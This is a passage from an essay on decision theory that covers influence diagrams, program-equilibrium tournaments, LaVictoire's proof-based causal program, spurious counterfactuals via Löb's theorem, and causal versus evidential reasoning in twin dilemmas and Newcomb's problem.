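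Hammond and colleagues use a hiring game in which each player's best policy depends on the other's. A worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. An automated system then sees whether he has a degree, but not his temperament, and decides whether to hire him. A job is worth 5 to him, and university costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. If h is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, hiring is worth 3h − 2(1 − h) and rejecting is worth −h, so the system should hire whenever h is above one third.

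Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. In another, everybody goes and the system hires only graduates. A worker who skipped university in the second equilibrium would save at most 2 and lose a job worth 5. Rejecting non-graduates doesn't lower the firm's payoff there, because there aren't any. Each side predicts the other correctly in both equilibria, though workers are better off in the first.

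Koller and Milch were interested in relevance mainly because it makes large games easier to solve. In their opening example, Alice decides whether to poison a tree of Bob's that blocks her view, and later whether to build a patio. Bob sees whether the tree is sick and decides whether to call a tree doctor. His decision relies on neither of hers, so one can solve for his rule first, then her patio rule and then her poisoning rule. One has to solve for decisions together if they rely on each other in a loop. Koller and Milch tried this on a game about landowners along a new road, who each care what their neighbours build. With only four landowners, the full table of strategies would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their method solved a game with 34 landowners in an hour and 21 minutes.

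### What arrows between actions leave out

Now suppose Alice is a deterministic program playing matching pennies. Bob reads her source code, works out that she will show heads, and lays down tails before she moves. The diagram has no arrow from her decision to his because he has not seen her coin, and turning it over afterwards would not change his. But if her programmer had written code that shows tails, Bob would have chosen heads. His decision rule depends on hers even though his action does not depend on her action.

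The same problem arises if Bob is a copy of Alice, meaning a second machine that runs her program on the same inputs. Changing the program before anyone copies it changes both coins, but changing one machine's output changes only that machine's coin.

Adding a chance node for the shared code to an influence diagram, with arrows into both decisions, would mean that both players know the code and can choose how to respond to it. The code would not determine what the players do, because the decision nodes would still be blank. MacDermott and colleagues use the source code as a common cause in their graph of the twin dilemma, but that graph is not an influence diagram.

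Hammond and colleagues say that the arrows in a game's diagram "only tell part of the story", because one player's policy may depend on another's. They add a node for each decision rule to represent this dependence. They mostly mean strategic dependence, as when a firm changes its hiring rule because workers have changed theirs. A copy's rule also changes with the original's, but neither agent is adapting to the other.

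The test for an equilibrium changes one player's rule and keeps the other's fixed. If the players are exact copies of one program, rewriting the program before it is copied can't do this, because it changes both players' rules. A causal decision theorist can reply that she is choosing an action, not rewriting her program, and that her action doesn't affect her copy's. So whether the diagram omits anything she needs depends on whether she takes herself to be choosing an action or a program.

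### Generating the diagram from the game's code

If the players are programs, perhaps a program could draw the diagram itself. *Decision Theories*, an online series, compares causal decision theory and its rivals as entrants in a tournament for computer programs. In an online discussion of such programs, a sceptic asked how a causal decision theorist's program would generate the right causal graph from the source code of the game and its opponent. A defender suggested building the graph from the game's code, with the opponent's code as one node.

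The obvious objection is that nobody can analyse arbitrary code, since Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The defender accepted this but called it a problem for computer science more than for decision theory, and said that under a good theory, easy problems should be easy to solve and hard problems hard. He also preferred Nash's approach to Turing's, because Nash's turns an infinite regress into a mixed strategy, while Turing's ends in an impossibility. The sceptic still wanted a procedure with no black boxes, but would have been interested in one that handled a wide range of opponents, even if not all of them.

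The defender seems right about the objection from arbitrary code. An evidential decision theorist also needs a probability for the opponent's move, so code that is too hard to analyse is just as much of a problem for her. When the opponent's code is simple, such as a program that always shows heads, one can put its rule into its node and calculate the best reply without looking for an equilibrium.

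Some opponents take the agent's source code as an input. In a correct graph of such a game, the agent's code is upstream of both its own move and the opponent's. More computing power would help to work out what the opponent does with the code, but it would not settle whether the agent should intervene on its action or on a node further upstream.

The appeal to Nash also requires a source of randomness that the opponent can't read. Suppose Alice's program chooses each move half the time, using a pseudorandom number generator whose starting value is written in her code. Bob can run the generator himself and win $1 in every round. If her program instead uses a physical coin tossed after Bob has chosen his move, reading her code doesn't help him, and he averages $0.

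## How a program can reason about its own output

A program that can read the game's code, its opponent's code and its own might not need a causal diagram. It could prove what outcome each option would lead to and choose the best one. In *Decision Theories*, Patrick LaVictoire shows that this method can fail badly even if every proof is correct. His corrected program chooses as a causal decision theorist would.

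### The tournament

In LaVictoire's imagined tournament, programmers submit programs that play each other in pairs. In each round, a program X and an opponent Y choose separately, and the payoffs to their programmers depend only on the two outputs. X receives the code of the game, the code of Y, and a number indicating whether X is player 1 or player 2. Y receives the matching inputs, so it can read X. X can also read itself, because a standard trick called quining lets a program reproduce its own code. Neither program can remember earlier rounds or rewrite itself, and each has its own source of randomness.

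Some entrants are serious attempts to win, while others, such as a program that always cooperates or a version of Newcomb's predictor, are there to test X. A programmer wants the highest average winnings and gains nothing from making others lose.

A cautious programmer could submit a program that always plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, but this misses chances to exploit weak opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, which only breaks even against an opponent that always plays rock. A program that reads the opponent's code can play paper and win every round.

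To do this, X needs an automated theorem prover that takes a statement about the code and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". LaVictoire assumes that the prover is sound, meaning it never returns a wrong answer. A sound prover can't answer every question. Suppose in matching pennies Y runs X's prover on the statement "Y shows heads", then shows tails if the answer is "true" and heads if it is "false". Either definite answer would be wrong, so the prover has to return "unknown". X therefore needs a fallback for when the prover returns "unknown".

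### Correct proofs that mislead

LaVictoire calls his first program naive decision theory. For each possible output a, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs a, X's payoff is u". If it proves such a statement for every output, it picks the output with the highest u. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy.

Let X choose between $5 and $10, with no opponent. (LaVictoire's own example has $1 and $10.) One would expect X to prove "if X takes the $5, it gets $5" and "if X takes the $10, it gets $10", and then to take the $10. But X might instead prove these three statements:

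1. X takes the $5.
2. If X takes the $5, it gets $5.
3. If X takes the $10, it gets $0.

X then compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, which makes the first statement true. The third is also true, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since X doesn't take the $10, it is true that if X takes the $10 it gets $0, and also that if X takes the $10 it gets $1 million. The prover has made no mistake, but X ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

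LaVictoire calls a statement like the third a *spurious counterfactual*. X can prove one only about an option it doesn't take, because a wrong payoff for the option it takes would make the statement false. X therefore receives the payoff it expected, so the result doesn't reveal the error.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem of the logician Martin Löb explains how X can prove, before choosing, that it takes the $5. The theorem is about formal systems that can do arithmetic and describe their own proofs. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

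Löb's theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts a system's proofs accepts "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S, yet the system itself can prove this only for the statements that it proves anyway. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1.

Let S be the statement "if X takes the $5, it gets $5, and if X takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose X's prover looks for a proof of S first, with no limit on the search. If S has a proof, the prover finds it, and X takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the game pays $5 for that choice, and the second half is true because X doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true. This argument uses only the code of X and G, so the formal system can carry it out too. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves S, so the prover finds a proof and X takes the $5.

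A more sensible prover would try short proofs first, and there is a very short proof that taking the $10 yields $10. But LaVictoire reports two results that make this a poor safeguard. Vladimir Slepnev used an argument like the one above to prove that someone could write a sound prover that misleads X. A pseudonymous contributor then proved that malicious code in the game can mislead X even when X's prover is good. In a tournament with public code, a rival might use such tricks to make every move look bad to X except the one that suits the rival.

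### Other fixes

A ban on X proving anything about its own output would be hard to enforce, because no program can recognise every statement about that output. A statement can describe X's output without naming X, for example as a claim about numbers that happen to encode X's code.

Alternatively, X could prove only how Y responds to each of X's outputs and look up the payoffs in a table. LaVictoire could not see how to exploit this version in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. However, someone has to supply the table, because X can't safely deduce it from the game's code. Spurious counterfactuals about Y's response could also make X take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against itself.

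A commenter on *Decision Theories* suggests a bolder rule, which he credits to Vladimir Nesov. If X ever proves that it won't take some option, it takes that option at once. Nesov calls this "playing chicken with the inconsistency". Suppose the prover showed that if X takes the $10, it gets $0. The game's code also implies that if X takes the $10, it gets $10, so X must not take the $10. If X has time to draw this conclusion before it chooses, the rule makes it take the $10, and a sound prover would have proved something false. The misleading proof therefore can't exist.

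### Substitution

LaVictoire chose a different repair, *substitution*, which means replacing a program's output in the code of a game with a fixed value and then computing the payoff. In the choice between $5 and $10, G's code amounts to "run X, then pay $5 if the output is 'five' and $10 if it is 'ten'". X replaces the instruction to run X with "ten" and computes a payoff of $10. It then does the same with "five" and computes $5.

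The result is a fact about what the payoff rule gives for a certain input. X's actual output doesn't affect it, so X can't make a wrong payoff correct by avoiding the option. If X takes the $5, the statement "if X takes the $10, it gets $0" is still true in logic, but X no longer relies on statements of that kind.

A calculator adding 6288 and 1048 can display only one correct answer, whereas one built to display the number it is about to display would be correct whatever it showed. With substitution, X's questions about payoffs have fixed answers, just as the sum does.

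Substitution resembles an intervention on a causal graph in that someone must specify where the action is. In the tournament, G's code contains an instruction that runs X and uses the result to calculate payoffs, so it is clear what to replace. In a world without such an explicit instruction, a program would first have to work out where it appears in that world.

### The causal program

LaVictoire's version of causal decision theory runs as follows:

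1. For every pair of outputs, substitute both into G's code and compute the payoff to each player.
2. Try to prove what Y outputs, given that Y receives G's code and X's code.
3. If this succeeds, output the best reply to Y's output.
4. If it fails, play X's part in a default Nash equilibrium.

X needs the first step even for the fallback, because it can't find an equilibrium without both players' payoffs. If X proves that Y randomises in certain proportions, it can calculate each option's expected payoff against that mixture.

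The code doesn't change during the round, so there is a fact about what Y outputs when it receives X's code. The second step is therefore not circular, even if Y bases its output on a forecast of X. If X's prover reaches an answer, soundness guarantees that the answer is right. X then combines it with a payoff table that doesn't depend on X's own output. X never relies on a conditional statement that might be true only because X avoids the option it describes.

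Sometimes the circularity makes the proof fail. In matching pennies, suppose X wins if the faces match, and Y runs X's code and shows the opposite face. If X proved that Y shows heads, X would show heads too, so Y would show tails and the proof would have been wrong. X can't prove that Y shows tails either, for the same reason. X therefore plays the equilibrium strategy instead and breaks even on average, because Y can't access X's source of randomness.

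Self-fulfilling proofs can still affect the result when there is more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose Y runs X's code and hunts whatever X hunts, and X's prover starts by looking for a proof that Y hunts hares. If it finds one, X hunts hares and Y does the same, so the statement is true. A version of Löb's theorem for limited searches then implies that the prover does find such a proof if it searches long enough, so both programs get 3. If the prover had first looked for a proof that Y hunts stag, both would have got 4. X forecasts Y's choice correctly and replies correctly to that forecast in both cases, but the order of the search determines which equilibrium they reach.

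When X compares its options in the third step, it uses the same output of Y for all of them. X may have used Y's forecast of X to work out that output, but it doesn't work out what Y would have forecast if X's output were different. In this sense, X treats its output as unable to affect Y's. LaVictoire compares this to supposing that Y's forecast is about some unrelated program.

The primer that opens *Decision Theories* treats this independence as the key property of causal decision theory. If X chose differently, everyone else's simultaneous choices would stay the same. A reader objected that causal and evidential decision theory also disagree when nobody else is involved, as when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The reader is right that independence from other players' choices can't be the whole difference between the theories, but it does describe what causal decision theory assumes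 about players who choose at the same time.

### What the program guarantees

If one option strictly dominates the others, X always picks it, because that option is the best reply to anything Y does and so is part of every equilibrium. LaVictoire also claims that X plays optimally in what he calls one-player games, in which Y's output doesn't depend on X's code and X's prover can deduce it. The second condition matters because if Y always hunts stag but its code is too tangled for X's prover to analyse, an X that hunts hares by default gets 3 when it could have had 4.

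He makes the same claim for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees X a minimum average payoff whatever Y does, and a best reply to Y's output, when X knows it, does at least as well. X can't be sure of more than that minimum, though it may miss a chance to beat a weak opponent whose code it can't analyse.

LaVictoire's broadest claim is that a rival, Y, can't exploit the program, X, in the sense that either X gets at least as much as it would in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, or Y gets no more than it would in that equilibrium. If so, a rival that cares only about its own winnings would have no reason to push X below its payoff in that equilibrium.

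The game below is a counterexample. X picks the row, Y picks the column, and X's payoff comes first.

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| X plays top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| X plays bottom | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |

Left strictly dominates right for Y, and X's best reply to left is top. The only equilibrium is therefore top and left, which gives X 3 and Y 2. But suppose Y's programmer submits a program that always plays right. X deduces this and plays bottom, its best reply. X gets 1 and Y gets 3, so Y does better than in the equilibrium and X does worse. Because X replies to whatever it can prove about Y, a rival can commit to a move by writing very simple code.

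LaVictoire describes a variant that might prevent this. It plays the best reply only if that is worth more than X's default equilibrium, and otherwise plays the default strategy. In this game, the variant would answer "always right" with top, and both players would get 0. A rival who expected this would do better to submit a program that plays left. But LaVictoire points out that the variant can get nothing against an opponent that plays the same option regardless. Here it would get 0, where the original program gets 1. The variant is better than the original only if rivals write their programs with X in mind.

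All of these claims assume that payoffs depend only on the two outputs. Someone could write an opponent that gives X its best outcome only if X is provably a causal decision theorist, or only if it provably isn't. LaVictoire excludes such opponents as unfair, because they aren't designed to maximise the payoffs listed for them.

### Running the program

In the *Decision Theories* version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the cooperator gets 10.

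Suppose Y is an unconditional cooperator. X finds the four pairs of payoffs by substitution, then proves from Y's code that Y cooperates. Cooperating would pay X 50 and defecting would pay 70, so X defects and Y gets 10. If Y is an unconditional defector, X proves that Y defects and compares 10 with 30. It defects again, and both players get 30. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so X would have defected even if its proofs had failed. (It also defects against a copy of itself.)

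In a stag hunt, X should hunt whatever Y hunts, so X's choice depends on what it learns from reading Y's code. A program that always played the same equilibrium strategy would choose wrongly either with an opponent that always hunts stag or with one that always hunts hares.

In LaVictoire's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a program P with payoffs of its own. P fills box B if it can prove that X will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The payoffs reward P for matching X's choice. With the usual dollar amounts for X and one point to P for a correct prediction, the game looks like this:

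| | P fills box B | P leaves box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| X takes only box B | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| X takes both boxes | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

Now that the predictor P has payoffs, Newcomb's problem has a Nash equilibrium. Taking both boxes is still dominant for X, and P's best reply is to leave box B empty. The causal program takes both boxes whether or not it can deduce what P does. P's prover is sound, so it can't prove that X takes only box B. P therefore leaves the box empty, and X gets $1,000.

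The naive program could do better if P predicted X by running X's code. It could then prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes only box B and $1,000 if it takes both, so it would take only box B and find it full. Neither statement would be spurious, since P's output would match X's. Substitution avoids misleading proofs by ignoring every logical connection between X's output and Y's, including the connection between a choice and an accurate forecast of it. Nesov's rule solves the problem of the $5 and the $10 without ignoring that connection. The risk of misleading proofs is therefore a good reason to abandon the naive program, but it doesn't by itself favour causal decision theory.

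## What the theory recommends against an exact copy

Substitution ignores any logical connection between a program's output and its opponent's. That connection is closest when the opponent runs the same source code on the same inputs. Causal decision theory may seem not to apply to such an opponent, because the agent needs to know what her copy will do, but it will do whatever she does, and she hasn't decided that yet.

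Causal decision theory requires only a probability for each thing the copy might do and a causal graph that shows what the agent's action affects. The agent can have a rough expectation of what the copy will do before she has finished deciding, just as people have rough expectations about their own future choices.

### The graph and the calculation

In a graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the shared source code to both actions, and from both actions to the agent's payoff. No arrow joins the two actions, because the copies choose in separate rooms. Suppose the code is deterministic and both copies receive the same inputs. The agent can't read the code, and her probability that it cooperates in this situation is p. There are four combinations of actions:

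| Agent | Copy | Agent's payoff | Probability before intervening | Under do(cooperate) | Under do(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 | p | p | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | $0 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Defects | Defects | $1,000 | 1 − p | 0 | 1 − p |

Intervening on the agent's action removes the arrow from the source code to that action. The arrow from the code to the copy's action stays, so the copy cooperates with probability p whichever action the agent considers. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting is worth $1,000 more for any value of p.

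Conditioning on cooperation would keep only the top row, worth $1,000,000, and conditioning on defection only the bottom row, worth $1,000. The two middle rows have probability zero until the agent intervenes, because exact copies with the same inputs can't act differently. Critics of causal decision theory think the agent should ignore those rows.

The resemblance affects the causal calculation through p, the agent's probability that her copy will cooperate. An agent who knows that she follows causal decision theory can work out that she will defect, so her p is 0 and she compares $0 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting. If she were sure that she would cooperate, her p would be 1 and she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. That comparison would give her a reason to defect, so she couldn't stay sure for long. But at any given moment she uses the same p for both options.

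### The causal program against itself

The tournament in *Decision Theories* may include exact copies of an entrant, but the entrant's programmer collects only what the original wins. The causal program therefore gives no weight to its copy's winnings. It tries to prove what its opponent outputs and plays the best reply. If it finds no proof, it plays its part in a default equilibrium. In the three derivations below, the game is symmetric and the programs receive no player numbers, so the original and its copy have the same inputs.

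In the prisoner's dilemma, the program defects whether it proves that the copy cooperates, proves that the copy defects, or proves neither. The prover can show this from the code without working out which of the three happens. Because the copy runs the same code, the prover can therefore prove that the copy defects, and the program's best reply is to defect too. Each copy gets $1,000. The prover could also prove that the two outputs must be equal, but the program has no step that would use this fact.

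The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Two copies with the same inputs will match unless their default involves randomness, but they could both hunt stag and get 4 each, or both hunt hares and get 3 each. The order of the proof search can determine which they hunt, as it did against an opponent that ran the program's code and hunted whatever the program hunted. Suppose the prover looks first for a proof that the copy hunts hares. Finding one would make the program hunt hares, and the copy would do the same because it has the same code and inputs. By Löb's theorem, the prover therefore does find such a proof if it searches for long enough, and both copies get 3. This happens even if their default is to hunt stag, because they never reach it. If the prover looks first for a proof that the copy hunts stag, both get 4.

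LaVictoire points out that the order in which a program looks for proofs is part of the program, so copies always share it. A programmer could therefore have the prover start with the matching outcome that has the highest payoff, which is the same outcome for both copies in a symmetric game. But this adds to causal decision theory, which requires only a best reply and so permits either outcome. If the prover instead checked proofs about stag and hares together in order of length, Löb's theorem would not settle the outcome in this way, because even if a proof about hares existed, the prover might find one about stag first.

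When a causal decision theorist reasons with probabilities, her choice depends on her initial confidence, much as the proof-searching agent's choice depends on the order of its search. She should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% confident that her copy will. If she starts out 60% confident, she leans towards hares, notices this, and becomes less confident that her copy will hunt stag. If she starts out 80% confident, she leans towards stag, and noticing this makes her more confident that her copy will hunt stag too. An evidential decision theorist who is sure that the copies will match compares 4 for stag with 3 for hares and hunts stag.

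In some games the best reply to either action is the other one. Suppose each copy must send a radio message on channel a or b, and each gets 1 if they choose different channels and 0 if they choose the same one. If the program proved that its copy chooses a, it would choose b. The copy has the same code and inputs, so it would choose b too, and the program would have proved something false. A sound prover proves nothing false, so no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out a proof that the copy chooses b, so the program has to use its default.

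In the two equilibria without randomness, the players choose different channels, but the copies have no way to tell which player is which. If both play the first player's part, they choose the same channel and get 0. In the remaining equilibrium, each chooses at random with equal probabilities. Each copy has its own source of randomness, so they choose different channels half the time and average 0.5. If they can't randomize, they must choose the same channel, and each would have done better by choosing the other one. Causal decision theory then gives no stable advice, because whichever channel the agent settles on, she should expect her copy to choose it too.

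The actual tournament gives each program a player number, so two copies have different inputs and may act differently. In the radio game, their default could be that player 1 takes channel a and player 2 takes channel b, and they would get 1 each if they used it. A proof that the copy takes channel a would also no longer contradict itself, since "player 2 takes a" and "player 1 takes b" can both be true.

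In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies of the causal program still defect when they are given different player numbers. But the numbers weaken the case for cooperating with a copy, because some programs cooperate as player 1 and defect as player 2. An agent who knows that her opponent has the same code can conclude that they will act alike only if she also knows that they have the same inputs or that the code ignores the differences.

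### The case for cooperating

Soares's essay on Minding Our Way presents the prisoner's dilemma as a "token trade". One player sits in a red room with a green token, and the other sits in a green room with a red token. Each can keep their token or give it to the other player. A token is worth $200 to the player whose room matches its colour and $100 to the other. If both give, each ends up with $200. If both keep, each has $100. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the keeper has $300.

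Keeping the token is worth $100 more than giving it, whatever the other player does. Soares objects to keeping it in what he calls the *mirror token trade*, where the agent plays against a copy of herself, but not when the opponent is an ordinary causal decision theorist, who will keep hers too. To make the copies' inputs identical, he suggests imagining a deterministic program that can't tell red from green. Both copies then do the same thing, so giving the token away guarantees $200.

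Soares and Fallenstein think the causal calculation goes wrong when it holds the copy's action fixed while varying the agent's own. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. With the copy's action held fixed, causal decision theory values defecting at 1 more than cooperating. But the same program produces both actions, so it is logically impossible for one copy to cooperate while the other defects. This constraint is not represented by an arrow in the causal graph, so an intervention does not preserve it.

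In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for cooperating with an exact copy. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. It and a perfect copy are far apart, in identical simulated rooms, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard also appears on the copy's, because the copy writes the same thing. The agent couldn't make the two boards differ even for a prize of $10 million. Carlsmith concludes that it can only choose between both sending and both taking, and that it should send.

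Carlsmith also thinks the agent is using the wrong probabilities in the causal calculation. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that the copy will take the $1,000. The causal values are then $10,000 for sending and $11,000 for taking. But if the agent sends, the copy will send too and the agent will receive $1,000,000, so $10,000 is far from what it should expect.

Carlsmith thinks the agent has some control over its copy, though not causal control, and he admits that this is strange. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, offers a less strange description. When two players work through the same simple calculation, it determines what both of them do, and neither player controls the other. To cooperate, they only need to share the reasoning that settles this one choice. Two people might both reason their way to hunting stag and yet draw quite different pictures if asked for a drawing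 that would make a child laugh. Carlsmith similarly argues that small copying errors, or a blue hat for one copy and a red hat for the other, would probably leave their choices strongly correlated.

### Which outcomes are possible?

According to Soares's *notes on can you control the past*, the dispute is about which outcomes belong in the payoff table, and nobody in it defends dominated actions. Defecting dominates if the table includes all four outcomes, but cooperating is plainly better if it includes only the two in which the agent and its copy choose the same action.

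Dweomite, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, replies that the two matching outcomes aren't both possible either. If the program's code makes it defect, it is just as impossible for both copies to cooperate as for only one to. From the false supposition that the program cooperates on these inputs, one can prove that the copy would have cooperated too, but also that it would still have defected. So logical impossibility can't rule out the mismatched outcomes without also ruling out one of the matching ones.

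A similar exchange followed when Soares reposted his essay on the mirror token trade to the online forum LessWrong. One commenter proposed deleting the impossible outcomes before applying causal decision theory, much as a chess program considers only legal moves. Another answered that a deterministic program in a deterministic world has only one possible outcome, so deleting every impossible outcome would leave the agent nothing to compare. If the agent instead deletes only the outcomes she can prove impossible, the result depends on how long she spends looking for proofs. She may also hurt herself by deleting too much, as the naive program did when it proved that it would take the $5.

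Carlsmith can answer that the mismatched outcomes are impossible as far as the agent knows. Before she decides, she doesn't know whether her code cooperates or defects, but she knows that the same code runs in both rooms, so only the two matching outcomes are consistent with what she knows. This answer seems right, and it explains why the argument is so persuasive. But a causal decision theorist agrees that the mismatched outcomes have probability zero before she intervenes. She denies that she should use this probability to compare her options. The argument from impossible outcomes therefore needs a further premise, that an agent should judge an action by what she would expect on learning that she had taken it. Evidential decision theorists accept that premise, while Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict without it. Their agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should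 conclude, and she supposes that her twin reaches whatever conclusion she does.

Dweomite also suggests writing these scenarios as source code and testing which strategies do best. This is easy for exact copies, because the test only has to call a program twice with the same inputs and pay out according to the table. A program that cooperates gets $1,000,000, and a program that defects gets $1,000. But this test compares two programs that face different opponents, so it can't show what the defecting program would have received if it had cooperated, which is what the two sides disagree about.

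### Is the copy's action beyond the agent's influence?

A causal decision theorist can agree that the copies will match and that two cooperators end up richer than two defectors. She still defects, because nothing she does affects the other room. In Carlsmith's example, the copies can be so far apart that even a light signal from one room would reach the other too late to influence the choice there. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein count Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce among those who think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy.

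This also gives her an answer about the $10,000. That figure is one side of a comparison in which defecting always comes out $1,000 ahead, not a forecast of how much she will have if she turns out to cooperate. She can say the same about the richer cooperators. Each of them faced a cooperator, and against one she would have left with $1,001,000. The difficulty with this second answer is that her opponent's choice isn't just bad luck, because her copy defects as a result of reasoning exactly as she does.

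The causal reply gains support from a case in which the copy chose an hour ago and a friend of the agent saw what it did. A friend who wants the agent to be as rich as possible will advise her to defect, whatever the copy did. (Carlsmith considers a friend like this in Newcomb's problem and feels the pull of her advice.) The agent knows what the advice will be without hearing it, so it seems perverse not to follow it. An evidential decision theorist would also defect if the friend told her what the copy had done, because she would then have information that her copy lacked, and their choices would no longer have to match. Without that information, she has to ignore advice that she knows a better-informed friend would give, which is a real drawback of cooperating. A causal decision theorist who follows the advice can infer that her friend saw the copy defect.

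Soares and Fallenstein grant that causal decision theory gives the right answer in a closely related case. If someone can change one machine's code after the copying but before the machine acts, she should make it defect. The other machine keeps the old code, so one action can vary while the other stays the same, and the middle rows of the table become possible. An agent running on unaltered code isn't in that position, because she will cooperate only if the code in both rooms cooperates. A causal decision theorist can reply that only an action's effects matter, however the action comes about. In both cases, defecting earns an extra $1,000 and doesn't affect the other machine. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the agent should also care about what her action reveals about the code.

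Real copies are rarely exact, and Soares and Fallenstein say it seems prudent to cooperate even if the opponent makes the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time. The evidential calculation then gives cooperating an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. All four outcomes are possible in this case, so the argument from impossible outcomes doesn't apply as it stands.

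In his notes, Soares sketches a proof that anyone who disagrees with his view about imperfect predictors must also disagree about perfect ones, because a problem can be split into the cases where the prediction is right and the cases where it is wrong. He thinks all the leading theories agree on how to combine these cases. If a copy matches the agent 90% of the time, this method favours cooperation. When the copy matches the agent, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 1. When it does the opposite, cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 3. On average, cooperating therefore pays 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 more than defecting.

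A causal decision theorist shouldn't divide the cases by whether the copy matches her, because her action must not causally influence the states she uses. If the copy has cooperated, she causes a match by cooperating and a mismatch by defecting. She can instead use the states "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects", and defecting yields 1 more in each.

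## Whether the theory ignores predictors

Critics often say that causal decision theory ignores predictors. They are right if they mean that it does not treat a choice as evidence about the prediction, though its defenders think it shouldn't. But its model of Newcomb's problem includes the prediction, and the theory takes a predictor into account whenever the agent's action can influence the prediction.

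### The prediction in the model

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that a causal decision theorist disconnects her action from her disposition, and so treats the action as if nothing had caused it. This describes the calculation fairly, but she still uses what she knows about her disposition to estimate p, the probability that box B is full.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her estimate depends heavily on what she expects to do:

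| What the agent expects to do | p | Value of taking only box B | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| She has no idea | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Take only box B | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| In general | p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

An agent who knows that she follows causal decision theory is in the top row. She expects to get $11,000 on average, as an outside observer would, so she isn't surprised when the box is empty. The predictor affects how much she expects to get, but not which option the theory ranks higher.

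The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how causal decision theory treats the predictor's 99% accuracy by dividing the possibilities differently, into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Neither option dominates now, since one-boxing pays more if the prediction is right and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong. A causal decision theorist asks how likely the prediction *would* be to be right if she took one box. That probability is p, because the prediction would be right only if the predictor had forecast one-boxing. If she took both boxes, the probability would be 1 − p. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) + $1,001,000 × p, which again comes to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would instead use 99% as the probability that the prediction is right, whichever option she was evaluating.

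### Refusing to use the choice as evidence

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) traces this calculation to causal decision theorists' assumption that a free decision is counterfactually independent of everything that isn't in its future, including a prediction already made. The agent can accept that one-boxers nearly always find a full box and still deny that this gives her a reason to take only one box.

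Opponents of causal decision theory think its users throw away good evidence, but using that evidence has odd results too. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* takes an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in box B unless she pays, say, $100,000. An evidential decision theorist knows that if she saw the contents, she would take both boxes, whatever she saw. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that the predictor forecast two-boxing, and with 99% accuracy, refusing has an expected value of only $11,000. Paying and then taking only box B has an expected value of $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. So she pays to avoid learning something she can't change, while a causal decision theorist would look for free. The evidential decision theorist can reply that refusing would be strong evidence that box B is empty, but that only restates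 the disagreement.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could set up a real Newcomb problem today. This is meant to answer philosophers who distrust intuitions about the problem because no real person will ever face such a predictor. As Lewis's calculation showed, the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and Neal argues that ordinary statistical patterns are enough for that. The predictor might use a participant's age and her grades in certain courses. Neal thinks it is clear that she should take both boxes in such a case, and it is hard to see why she should give up $1,000 because of her grades.

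If the participant knew exactly how the predictor used her age and grades, she could work out the prediction herself. Her choice would then tell her nothing more about it, and evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both boxes. To avoid this, Neal requires that nothing she knows, including her thoughts so far about the problem, changes how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given either choice. He also limits his argument to modest predictors. He thinks a nearly perfect one would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which raises the question of whether she is herself the simulation.

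### When an action does affect a prediction

The causal verdict could easily change without two of Neal's other conditions. The predictor must fill the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate, since otherwise her thinking might influence the prediction. Participants must also have no reason to choose with a later prediction in mind, which probably means nobody can play twice.

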